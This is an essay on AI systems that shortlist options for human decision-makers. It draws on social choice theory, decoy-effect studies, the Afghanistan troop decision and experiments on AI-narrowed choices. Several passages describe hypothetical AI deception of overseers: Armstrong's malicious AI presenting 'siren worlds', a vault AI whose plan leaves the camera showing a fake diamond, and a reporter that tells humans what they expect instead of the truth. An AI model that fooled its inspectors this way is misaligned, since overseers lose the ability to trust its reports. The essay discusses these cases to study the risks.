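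The search also chose policies that nobody could carry out. Four researchers judged each policy, and a single vote of "nonviable" excluded it. That left 22 of the 31 policies on political manipulation, or about four million combinations. When cost had no weight, however, the score no longer included whether a policy was possible, so the exclusion didn't apply, and 67% of the runs selected at least one nonviable policy. One example was a law against using AI to misrepresent the facts, which the panel thought would conflict with free speech. Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding such policies whatever the weights.

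The researchers also found that repeated searches often ended with different combinations that scored about equally well, and they thought this variety could be a useful start for a debate. They warn against automating the process, and say such simulations should "support, never replace, decision-makers" early in planning. They want people to check the results, and they want data from those affected by the policy. One search cost between $60 and $180 and took a couple of days, so a government department could easily afford to run one instead of consulting the public.

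### Options that look good to the judge

In 2014, Stuart Armstrong described an extreme version of a search that learns to produce whatever its judge approves. In his thought experiment, a malicious AI designs whole future worlds, and people inspect each one before deciding whether to make it real. The AI has to carry out the inspection and the approved plan honestly, so it can only choose which worlds to present. But any test that people can apply is much simpler than a world, so the AI can design what Armstrong called a siren world, which passes every test and contains as much suffering as possible where nobody looks.

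He argued that the danger remains even without the malicious AI. If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will find it and rank it near the top. He also described "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but rank first because they impress the inspector most. For example, a world where people constantly say they are happy may rank above one where they really are.

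Armstrong suggested searching less hard, either by accepting any option that meets a set standard or by searching only a small set of realistic options. He proposed 25 yes-or-no decisions, which give about 33 million combinations, and thought so few were unlikely to include a marketing world. The county's 30 million ambulance plans are about as many, and each is only a list of ten sites, which leaves little room to hide anything. The worry applies more to tools that write a detailed battle plan or policy from scratch, because the number of possible texts has no practical limit.

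Critics replied that a lower standard doesn't make an option better in ways nobody measured. A plan that merely keeps the average wait under 12 minutes may cope with ice as badly as the fastest plan does. If the board wants a plan that copes with ice, it has to measure how well each plan does so. The critics are right, so a modest search protects against only some errors and can't replace good criteria.

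Another reply was that a small random sample should contain the same proportion of bad options as the full set, so searching less gains nothing. Armstrong answered that the danger depends on whether the sample contains even one siren. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is good and one in ten million is a siren. A random sample of 10,000 plans will contain about ten good ones and has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a siren. A search through all 30 million plans will find about three sirens, which could fill a shortlist of three if they score highest. Sampling works only if sirens are much rarer than good plans. The proportions here are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real planning tool.

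The argument also assumes that an option can do better on the tests by doing worse on something they leave out. Where the two go together, searching harder improves both. The German waiting list shows that they can conflict, because the list got shorter as more patients died or became too ill.

### The camera and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center, examines a related problem through an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A learned model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted video, and the software carries out the actions with the best-looking result. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, so the predicted video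 would look perfect.

People who pick from a shortlist are often in the same position, because they judge a plan by a few predicted figures. Suppose the county's software could also propose new procedures for the call centre. It might propose that staff close a call as soon as they refer the patient to a doctor, which stops the response timer. Recorded response times would improve even though patients were still waiting.

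More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor at once. They prefer to use the prediction model itself, which must somehow represent the tampering to predict the false picture. People could train a second part of the AI, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

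The reporter is hard to train because people can supply correct answers only for simple cases that they understand. It could learn to translate what the prediction model represents into plain language, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the video would say. Both methods give the same answers whenever the person is right, so training on those cases doesn't determine which one the reporter learns. They give different answers only when the video fools the person, which is when an honest answer matters most.

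This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible way a training method could fail, without estimating how often it would. They accept that people could avoid the problem by refusing to use systems that choose plans nobody understands, but they fear such systems will work so well that somebody will use them anyway. A planning staff that believes its enemy has faster software would feel pressure to use one.

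Many of today's shortlists are easier to check. A conventional ambulance simulator tracks every caller, so an analyst can list the callers who died under each plan, where they lived and how long they waited. A neural network trained to predict only the average wait can't produce this list, but the county can still run its three finalists through the slower conventional simulator and read the list before choosing.

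## Does a short list take too much of the choice away?

Suppose the official has checked all three ambulance plans on her list and judged them sound. If they are three versions of North that differ at only one site, her decision still comes close to a pseudo-choice, a formally offered choice that can't change the outcome in any way that matters. To say how close, we need a way to compare how much choice different lists give.

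### Counting the options

The obvious measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms rule out every other measure:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** any list with only one option gives as much freedom as any other list with only one option.
- **Strict monotonicity:** a list of two different options gives more freedom than either of them alone.
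- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two lists doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Call the three versions of North N₁, N₂ and N₃, and compare them with a list of two very different plans, Central (C) and South (S). Writing ~ for "gives as much freedom as" and ≻ for "gives more freedom than", the argument runs as follows:

1. {N₁} ~ {C}, because neither offers a choice. Adding N₂ to both gives {N₁, N₂} ~ {C, N₂}.
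2. {N₂} ~ {S} for the same reason. Adding C to both gives {C, N₂} ~ {C, S}.
3. So {N₁, N₂} ~ {C, S}, and any two lists of two options tie in the same way.
4. {N₁, N₃} ≻ {N₁} by monotonicity. Adding N₂ to both gives {N₁, N₂, N₃} ≻ {N₁, N₂}.
5. So {N₁, N₂, N₃} ≻ {C, S}.

The axioms therefore imply that the three near-copies give the official more freedom than the two different plans. Few people would agree, and Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options the "naive principle". Rejecting the conclusion means giving up an axiom, and independence looks like the weakest because it ignores how similar a new option is to those already on the list. Adding N₂ to a list that already contains N₁ gives the official almost nothing new, but adding it to a list that contains only Central gives her a real alternative.

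### What counts as another option?

Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that counting also ignores how good the options are. By that measure, three terrible plans give as much freedom as three excellent ones. One repair is to count only the options a reasonable person might pick from the list, so a plan that parks all ten ambulances outside the county hall would not count.

This excludes absurd options well but is less effective at excluding near-copies. Each of the three versions of North sends the tenth ambulance to a different village, and a reasonable person living in any of those villages might prefer the version that serves it, so all three would count. To get the answer most people expect, we would have to ask what a reasonable official might want for the whole county, and she may hardly care which village gets the tenth ambulance.

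Another approach measures how different the options are. If the three versions of North differ at one site and Central and South differ at seven, the list with Central and South has the wider range. But somebody has to decide which differences matter. Two plans with no sites in common can give every village the same wait, and changing a single site can determine whether anyone across the river gets an ambulance in time. A measure of range can also favor a bad plan, such as one that puts ten ambulances outside the county hall, because it is unlike the others.

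Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) object that diverse options don't guarantee diverse choices. They instead measure how far a list lets people reveal their differences. If the county board's members disagree about speed and village waits, they can show it by voting between Central and South, but not by voting among three versions of North. But a unanimous vote wouldn't prove that the members lacked freedom, because, as Gaballo and Savaglio point out, people in a democracy may all freely choose the same thing.

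Raz, the philosopher who wrote about the lawyer and the clarinettist, thought that people need an adequate range of options to lead an autonomous life, and that variety matters more than number. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live, who can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The man makes choices all day, but none of them affects how his life goes. Raz was writing about whole lives, so his standard doesn't apply directly to an official with a list of plans, but it suggests checking whether the list contains different answers to the question people care about. For the county, that might be whether to keep a station on the far side of the river. On that question, a list of two plans, one with the station and one without, offers a choice that a list of 50 plans without the station doesn't.

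Someone who cares only about results would reject all these measures and say that a list is as good as its best option, so an official given only the best plan loses nothing. But this holds only if somebody knows which plan is best, and nobody can know that when the reasons don't settle the matter.

### When the menu changes the right choice

Sen also argued that the right choice can depend on what else is available. A guest may take an apple from a bowl that holds two, but leave the last one for somebody else. Standard theories of rational choice treat this as inconsistent, because whether she prefers an apple to nothing shouldn't depend on whether there is a second apple. Sen thought it made perfect sense, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

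The same can happen with a plan that closes the far station. If every affordable plan closes a station somewhere, the official can defend this one to the villagers as a sacrifice that somebody had to make. But closing their station looks callous if another plan would keep every station open for €20,000 more, even though the plan she chose has the same cost and effects in both cases. An official who never sees the more expensive plan may therefore make a choice she would have thought wrong if she had known about that plan.

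### The power to write the list

A list can also work against the chooser even when she knows exactly what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied elections in which a school board or public agency proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. They call whoever makes the proposal the agenda setter. If the voters say no, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. The setter wants the largest budget it can get, so its problem is to

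maximise *E*, subject to at least half the voters preferring *E* to the fallback

where *E* is the proposed spending.

The result is easy to see with one chooser instead of an electorate. Suppose the official decides what percentage of the ambulance budget to spend on the villages. Her ideal is 50, the status quo is 20, and she always prefers whatever is closer to 50. Her list contains 75 and 79. She picks 75, because it is 25 points from her ideal and the status quo is 30 points away. Nobody forced or deceived her, and both options were better for her than the status quo. But 75 is as far from her ideal as 25 would be, and a plan at 50 may have been feasible.

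If she may add an option, she adds 50 and picks it.

A right to reject the list wouldn't have helped, since she would only get 20. Her limit changes with the fallback:

| Status quo | Highest figure she would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

The worse the status quo, the more the setter can get. From this, Romer and Rosenthal conclude that, surprisingly, a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, because the setter can then no longer threaten them with no service at all.

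A later rule change in Oregon provided a test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, such a district could spend at least the same dollar amount as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this guarantee sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

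Asking for a new list after each decision may not solve the problem either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each starting from whatever the voters last approved. If the possible policies are varied enough, the setter ends up with her favourite outcome, whatever policy was in place at the start.

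In an invented example of how this could happen, three board members each want ambulance shifts for their own district, and each district has four shifts. The chair, who represents a fourth district with none, makes all the proposals.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Chair's district | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
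| Second proposal | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 and 3 |

The chair wins every vote by two to one and ends with nine of the twelve shifts. These members are short-sighted, but in Ali and colleagues' model the voters look ahead and still lose. The chair needs the members' interests to conflict so that she can win with a different majority each time. She couldn't do this to a single official with stable preferences, who would never accept a step away from their own ideal.

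None of this requires bad intentions. Romer and Rosenthal say that a school superintendent who asks for too much may sincerely believe that the community needs it. Software can have the same effect without any beliefs. Suppose a developer programs it to minimise village waits and, to save everyone time, to drop any plan that the official would probably reject. The software is then solving the same problem as Romer and Rosenthal's setter, and its best answers will be plans that the official would only just accept.

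The model's remedy is the right to amend the list, but in practice the official also has to know what to add. She can easily write down "fifty", but finding ten sites that produce it may take another search. A right to add options is therefore of little use unless she can also have them simulated.

### The option nobody picks

The official in this model has fixed preferences, but real people's preferences can depend on which options are listed, including ones they would never choose.

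Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers. In one example, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70, so neither is better on both counts. The researchers could then add a decoy, such as a third six-pack for $1.80 with a rating of 40, which is worse than the first but cheaper than the second.

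Adding a decoy raised the share of the product it made look good, the target, by an average of 9.2 percentage points, though only 2% of choices went to the decoys themselves. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The most effective decoys, which added 13 points, scored even lower than the target where the target was already weak, as the third beer does when it makes a rating of 50 look less bad. When the same students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only about three points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

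The official may see a dominated plan even if a filter removes such plans from the shortlist. Suppose the county's present arrangement is South, and the software shows it beside the new plans for comparison. Central beats South on both speed and cost, but North doesn't beat it on both, so South is an unintended decoy for Central. The official still needs to see the present arrangement to tell whether either new plan is an improvement.

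Being in the middle helps an option too. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) asked 372 students to choose between products, with the same product sometimes in the middle of the range and sometimes at the end. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of needing repair won 48% of choices when the others had 8 and 24 functions, but 26% when they had 24 and 32. Across 11 such comparisons, a product's share was an average of 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. Some of this difference may come from the change of rivals, but a similar effect appeared with batteries when students could see the extra option but not choose it. So even a plan marked "rejected" or "not available" might influence the official.

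Simonson also told some students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons, and promised the others confidentiality. Among students promised confidentiality, a beer or car's share was on average about 24 points higher when the decoy favoured it than when the decoy favoured its rival. Among those who expected to be evaluated, the average gap was about 41 points. A decoy makes the option it favours easier to defend, because nobody can dispute that this option beats the decoy on every count. The compromise effect was no stronger among students who expected to justify themselves, at least in this larger study. An official who has to explain her decision in public may therefore think harder about it and still be more vulnerable to a decoy.

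The participants were students making imaginary purchases, and later experimenters often failed to find the decoy effect when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph instead of reading a number. But shortlists usually describe each plan in a few numbers, so those failures give little reason to think shortlists avoid the effect.

In the budget example, the official is not attracted to 79, but showing it alongside the status quo of 20 makes 75 the middle option.

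### "You have essentially given me one option"

In late 2009, President Obama was deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan, where the United States already had 68,000. Woodward's *Obama's Wars* describes a meeting on 11 November at which Admiral Mullen, the head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented four options: 85,000 more troops, 40,000, 30,000 to 35,000, and 20,000.

Obama said that the first and last weren't realistic. The third, labelled 2A, was the 40,000-troop option with the decision on the final brigade put off for a year. He asked whether 2A was just option 2 without that brigade, and General McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, said yes. "You have essentially given me one option," Obama told them. Mullen replied that they had tried to present a range but believed McChrystal's option was the best.

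How many options Obama had depends on how they are counted. The list had four, but only two were realistic, and those two were so similar that they could count as one. The list also resembled the students' product lists, with the recommended figure between a much larger one and two smaller ones, although nothing in Woodward's account shows that anyone arranged it that way on purpose.

Robert Gates, the defense secretary, agreed that they owed the president another option. According to Woodward, it never came, and Obama helped to design his own. He dictated a six-page document that sent 30,000 troops, let Gates add up to 3,000 in exceptional circumstances, and began the withdrawal in July 2011. The earlier plan would have taken six years to return to 68,000 troops. Obama's option moved the turning point much earlier, but Woodward thinks the military still got almost all the troops it wanted.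 A colonel on the White House staff had warned Obama that he would probably have to replace McChrystal if he chose something quite different. Such a consequence can keep a chooser from taking an option that is formally open to him.

Obama then used the same kind of power himself. He told the commanders to say at once if they couldn't support his plan, and that the only alternative was to send some 10,000 to 11,000 trainers. The military considered that the riskiest option, so the commanders all accepted his plan.

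It is unclear whether anyone set out to restrict Obama's choice. He complained privately that the military was "cooking" the process. Douglas Lute, a general on his staff, suspected General Petraeus of steering the president but thought McChrystal had no such plan. Small Wars Journal, a military affairs site, suggested a simpler explanation in 2010. If all the advisers favoured a large counterinsurgency campaign, the president shouldn't have been surprised that all their options called for at least 30,000 more soldiers. The site put part of the blame on Obama.

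Woodward relied on interviews with officials and on documents they gave him, and *Obama's Wars* isn't a comprehensive account, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Obama's press secretary thought the book showed a "thoughtful, vigorous policy process", the Daily Herald reported. Even if the process was vigorous, the two realistic options on the November list were nearly the same.

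### Why not show everything?

An officer could be given a longer list, but she can't read 300 battle plans in ten minutes. By Pattanaik and Xu's measure, she would still have more freedom than an officer with ten plans. That seems wrong, even if all 300 plans are very different, because she can't choose a plan she hasn't looked at.

Some psychologists claim that a long list does further harm by causing choice overload, in which people faced with too many options put off choosing or regret their choice. In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered tastings of either 24 jams or 6 in a Californian grocery shop. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

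Other researchers have often failed to find such an effect. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments and found that the average effect of having more options was close to zero. A later analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload does occur in some cases, such as when options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. Both conditions fit an official comparing ambulance plans. But unlike jam shoppers, she can't leave without choosing, and a developer can't learn from jam experiments whether to show her three plans or twelve.

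Choice overload is therefore a weak argument for very short lists. Limited time is a better one, but its strength depends on the deadline. A commander with a minute to decide may have time to compare three options, while the lung committee had weeks to repair its policy and could study more of them.

People who object to machine-made shortlists should also consider what would replace them. Presidents, ministers and generals have always relied on staffs to narrow their options, and the Afghanistan review shows how badly staffs can do it. A human planner might think of ten ambulance plans and never consider the other 30 million. Software that tests a million plans and shows an official three may not leave out any that the planner would have offered, and it may well include one that no planner would have thought of.

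### When software writes the list

Three things change when software replaces the staff, and one is scale. A staff officer usually judges each option separately before dropping it, even if hastily. A developer writes one rule, and the software applies it to millions of plans. If the rule is poor, nobody gets a chance to notice the good plans it discards. But a developer can also improve every later list by correcting the rule once, whereas a commander with a narrow-minded staff may have to persuade or replace each officer.

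Another problem is that many users may rely on the same software. Suppose ten counties have their own planners, and each set of planners has a 30% chance of missing a good type of plan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. Some county will almost certainly adopt the plan, and the others can copy it. If all ten instead buy the same software, and it has the same 30% chance of missing the plan, there is a 30% chance that they all miss it. On average, three counties miss the plan in either case, but with shared software they are much more likely never to learn of their mistake, because no neighbour has adopted the plan.

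Real planners aren't fully independent, since they attend the same schools and read the same manuals. Obama's advisers largely agreed even though they were separate people. Counties with the same software could also enter different criteria. But if most keep the vendor's default settings, their lists will probably differ less than lists written by ten human staffs.

The last difference is opacity. Obama found out that two of his options were nearly the same by asking the people who wrote them. An official can discover the same thing by overlaying her three plans on a map, but the map won't show her why other plans are missing, and there may be nobody in the room who knows. But software can record every plan it rejects and the rule that removed it, while human staffs rarely write down ideas they dismissed in conversation. The contract between the vendor and the county usually determines whether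 the official can see that record.

### Options that disappear over time

Even if each list gives the official a fair choice, the choices could narrow from year to year. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI can have this effect even if it is truthful and does exactly what people intend. They are mainly concerned with future systems far more capable than people, but they illustrate the argument with simple simulations.

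In the first, a simulated person repeatedly picks one of four actions at random. The actions give rewards of 1, 4, 10 or 100, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so all four have the same average reward of 1. An AI watches 10,000 choices, keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and treats the action with the highest estimate as best. It favoured the four actions 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, whereas a fair AI would favour each 25% of the time. The estimates for the riskier actions vary more, so some of those actions have the highest estimate more often, much as happens with noisy estimates in a search through ambulance plans.

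The later simulations let the person's values change. When the values only drift at random, the person keeps using all four actions about equally. Mitelut and colleagues then let the AI's suggestions raise the value of the suggested action slightly, by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. Over time, the person comes to use mostly one action and hardly uses the other three. Preventing the AI from updating its estimate of the person's values slows this but doesn't stop it.

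Such a small push can matter because it is always in the same direction. Random steps of one unit mostly cancel out, and after 10,000 of them a value is typically about 100 units from where it started. A push of 1/200 of a unit at each step adds up to 50 units over the same period. After 40,000 steps, the push and the typical random movement each amount to about 200 units.

However, the simulation assumes that every suggestion changes what the person values. Nobody measured this effect in real people, and the result follows largely from the assumption. The official also picks an ambulance plan once a year, not 10,000 times, so the argument applies less to the county than to a planning tool that officers use many times a day.

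Options can disappear from the county's lists more simply, through the official's own earlier choices. If she picks a plan without the far station, the county may sell the building and its crew may move away. The next year, plans that use the station will be missing from the option space or cost too much to reach the list. If the software also learns from her past picks, it will have no evidence that anyone wanted such a plan. She may make a reasonable choice every year and never decide that the county should lose the ability to serve the villages from nearby.

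Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to treat people's future options as a goal in its own right, separate from whatever task they are doing. They measure a person's freedom by adding up the value of every goal open to that person:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ)

where *f* reflects both how much a goal contributes to the person's well-being and whether he or she can achieve it. This avoids the trouble with plain counting, since a worthless option adds nothing. But a large gain on one goal could make up for losing another completely. To discourage that, they multiply the new value of any goal that an action makes worse by a penalty factor, ζ.

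The formula as written doesn't do this. Suppose two goals are worth 10 each, and an action raises one to 25 and destroys the other. The destroyed goal is now worth zero, and multiplying zero by ζ still gives zero. The total rises from 20 to 25, so the action counts as an improvement whatever ζ is. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost would fix this. With a penalty of one point for every point lost, the total would be 25 − 10 = 15, and the action would count as a loss.

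They also simulated a hard limit on how much the AI could lower the value of any option, and all four actions stayed in use. They call that result trivial because the limit directly rules out the loss. The county could adopt a similar rule and keep every station building for five years after the station closes. It would then pay for empty buildings, which might be worthwhile for the only station across the river but not for one of three on the same road.

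## What do experiments show when AI limits people to fewer options?

Most of the problems described so far with the official's shortlist come from arguments and models. A few experiments have given real people a list of options shortened by AI or a simulated AI. People with the shorter list often performed better, mainly because the software had removed some options that would have been mistakes. These results support narrowing the options when everyone agrees on what counts as success, but none of the experiments covers cases where people disagree about it.

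### Ten drone emergencies

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) and *Don't blame me* describe the same experiment. Both report the same 274 participants and identical test results for accuracy and speed, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying itself in a simulation. Near the end of each video, an alarm sounded for a problem such as stronger wind or a failed propeller. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named place. Depending on the group, participants could choose from all six, four, two or only one. The screen greyed out the rest, supposedly on an AI's advice. Participants had seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all. The AI was simulated, and in the first nine rounds it always kept the one action that would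 save the drone.

The people with one option made better decisions than every other group. The experiment's design produced this result, because their only option was the correct one and they could fail only by not taking it. They were also faster, taking about 2.9 seconds by the ninth round, compared with about 3.5 in the other groups.

More surprisingly, people with two, four and six options didn't differ significantly in accuracy or speed. This is probably because the researchers kept the wrong actions that people had picked most often in an earlier study, so someone with two options had to choose between the right action and a very tempting mistake. A regression in *Give Me a Choice* implies that people with two options were right only about half the time at the first measurement, which is no better than chance. Removing only options that nobody would have picked shortens a list without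 making the choice easier.

However, each group had only about 70 people, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. In the same regression's estimates, people with six options were about 15 percentage points behind those with two at the first measurement and almost level with them by the ninth round. Cutting six options to two may therefore help beginners.

### Feeling responsible for a crash nobody could prevent

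In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. The researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one failure before rating the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. People with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. Again, whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference. The groups also did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the AI's developer.

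*Don't blame me* concludes that participants felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But in the round they were rating, all six actions failed, so even the people with six options had only a pseudo-choice. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, none of them was responsible, because none of them could have prevented the crash. The appearance of a choice may have been enough to make people feel responsible, or they may have been judging their role over the whole session, in which their choices had mattered for nine rounds. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants rated their responsibility only once, after the unavoidable crash.

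In either case, an official who signs one of three nearly identical plans may feel that she made the decision, but that feeling is poor evidence that she did.

Four times during the session, participants also rated how free they felt to make their own decisions and how meaningful they found the work. People with one option felt less autonomous than every other group. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did, though their motivation was about the same. The table gives the differences between the one-option group and the others in points on the seven-point scale, calculated from the published regression.

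| Asked after round | Lower autonomy by | Lower meaningfulness by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

The effect on meaningfulness grew stronger over time. The difference in autonomy had stopped growing by the fifth round, although Faas and colleagues write that both effects grew stronger over time. Participants used the system for only about ten minutes, so we don't know whether someone who did this job for a year would become more discouraged or get used to it.

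Among people with at least two options, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. Feeling free may help people concentrate, or success may have made them feel more autonomous. Participants learned after every round whether they had saved the drone, and those who kept saving it had good reason to agree that they could prevent crashes.

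Faas and colleagues see this as good news for designers, because removing bad options needn't make people feel less autonomous as long as they still have some choice. They also acknowledge the risk that designers could use pseudo-choices to maintain that feeling of autonomy.

### How close to the best is close enough?

The drone study's simulated AI never removed an action that would have saved the drone. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a real AI that could be wrong. In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 games in which a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire spreads at random to neighbouring tiles, which are more likely to catch if they have more trees. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the player's score is the number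 of tiles still green.

The AI is a neural network trained on 150,000 practice games. For each burning tile, it estimates how well the rest of the game would go if the player put out that tile. The software rescales these estimates to scores from 0 to 1 and lets the player choose only among the tiles that satisfy

*score* + *W* ≥ *best score* − ε

Here ε is a number from 0 to 1 that the researchers set, and *W* is a small random boost, usually below 0.02, for every tile except the best. With the boost, players' average results change smoothly with ε, which makes it easier to search for the best value of ε.

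Suppose five tiles are burning and ε is 0.10, so a tile needs at least 0.90 after its boost. The estimates below are invented.

| Tile to put out | Further tiles expected to burn | Score | Can the player choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.00 | Yes |
| B | 21 | 0.95 | Yes |
| C | 22.2 | 0.89 | Only with a boost of at least 0.01, which happens about one time in three |
| D | 28 | 0.60 | No |
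| E | 40 | 0.00 | No |

At ε = 0, the player could choose only tile A, and at ε = 1 she could choose any of the five, just as people without support could.

Under this rule, the length of the list varies with the situation, so the player gets several options when several moves are good. But what counts as close depends on how bad the worst tile is. If the software rescales the scores on every turn, as the description suggests, three tiles with expected losses of 20, 20.2 and 21 would score 1, 0.8 and 0. With ε at 0.10, the software would remove the middle option even though its expected loss is only a fifth of a tile higher than the best option's.

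Players did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best setting, they lost 29.65% fewer tiles than people playing alone and 2.31% fewer than the AI playing alone. For example, if people alone lost 50 tiles, people with the shortlist would lose about 35 and the AI about 36.

The AI could therefore have achieved about 94% of the improvement without a player. The 2.31% advantage over the AI was statistically significant, but the researchers found the best setting by comparing results from the same games, so the figure is probably a little too high, for the same reason that the top ambulance plan's predicted result is.

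### Why a forced list can beat both

Still, the combination did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the game, this advantage more likely came from the player and the AI making different mistakes than from the player knowing something the AI didn't, because both apparently saw the same map. Straitouri and colleagues mention people who could have such extra knowledge in other settings, such as a doctor who has talked with the patient or an officer who knows what resources are available in a disaster.

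When each decision has one right answer, the arithmetic is simple:

*accuracy with a list* = *chance that the list contains the answer* × *chance that the person then picks it*

Suppose the AI's top choice is right 70% of the time, a person alone is right 50% of the time, and a list of the AI's top two choices contains the answer 90% of the time. If the person picks the answer 80% of the time when it is on the list, the two together are right 72% of the time, which is better than either alone. If the person picks it only 75% of the time, they are right 67.5% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

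The shortlist has to contain the right answer often enough to make up for the mistakes of the person choosing from it, while staying short enough for her to choose well. It also spares her from deciding when to trust the AI, which people often do badly. If she can't choose anything outside the list, she can't pick the wrong options that the software has removed, but she also can't correct the software when it removes the right answer.

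### Lists with a promise attached

This method comes from earlier work on classification, the task of choosing the correct label for something, such as the object in a photograph. Software can give the person a prediction set, a list of labels that might be right, instead of a single guess. A common way to make one is conformal prediction, which uses cases with known answers to decide how long the lists must be.

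Suppose a designer wants the lists to contain the right label about 90% of the time and has 120 photographs with known labels. For each one, the designer subtracts the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1, so a high number means the classifier did badly. The designer sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 109th, which leaves about 90% at or below it. If that number is 0.85, the list for each new photograph includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15, or 15%. A photograph rated 50% cat, 30% dog, 16% bear and 4% everything else gets a list of cat, dog and bear. To get the right label on the list more often, the designer would have to accept longer lists.

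The researchers who first proposed forcing experts to choose from an AI's shortlist tested the idea on simulated experts, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then tested it on 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023). The participants labelled distorted photographs of objects such as chairs, knives and boats. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

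Under the strict version, participants had to pick a label from the list. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let them choose any label. People were more accurate under the strict version at every competitive list setting, even though the lenient version gave them a way out when the right label was missing. Presumably they chose "Other" too often when the list contained the right label and not often enough when it didn't.

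That result counts against giving the official a right to add options, at least if people use that right as badly as these participants did. But in the experiment, a photograph of a chair has a correct label whatever the participant wants. When the official asks for a plan with shorter village waits, she may be correcting the criteria rather than misjudging a fact.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the value of prediction sets to decision-makers is still unclear, because it is uncertain how the promised coverage (how often the sets contain the right answer) relates to people's goals and strategies. That coverage is also only an average. If 80% of cases are easy and their sets contain the right answer 98% of the time, overall coverage is still 90% when the sets for the hard cases, where people may need help most, contain it only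 58% of the time.

### Who gets hurt when the average improves?

A shortlist can raise people's average accuracy and still cause mistakes they wouldn't have made without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call such mistakes counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

Suppose people alone label 76 of 100 photographs correctly. The lists then leave out the right label for ten photographs, including four that people would have labelled correctly alone. People will now get those four wrong, but if they choose well from the other 90 lists, the total may still rise to 86.

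The researchers can estimate this harm before anyone uses the lists, but only by assuming that someone who finds the right label on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still includes it. On that assumption, the harm in the example is exactly four photographs. No experiment can test the assumption directly, because the same person can't answer the same question at the same moment with two different lists.

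A weaker assumption, which researchers can test, is that shorter lists containing the right label help people on average. This allows a list to confuse some people as long as it helps at least as many others. In the example, people working alone mislabel 18 photographs whose lists contain the right label. At most, the lists could correct all 18 of these mistakes and cause 18 new ones elsewhere, so the lists do harm on between four and 22 photographs.

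The method lets a designer cap the average harm. Data from two studies of human participants showed a trade-off between harm and accuracy. Accepting four new mistakes in return for 14 corrections seems reasonable for photographs. If the photographs were patients, the four people harmed would be different from the 14 helped and would not benefit from the higher average accuracy.

### The experiment that is missing

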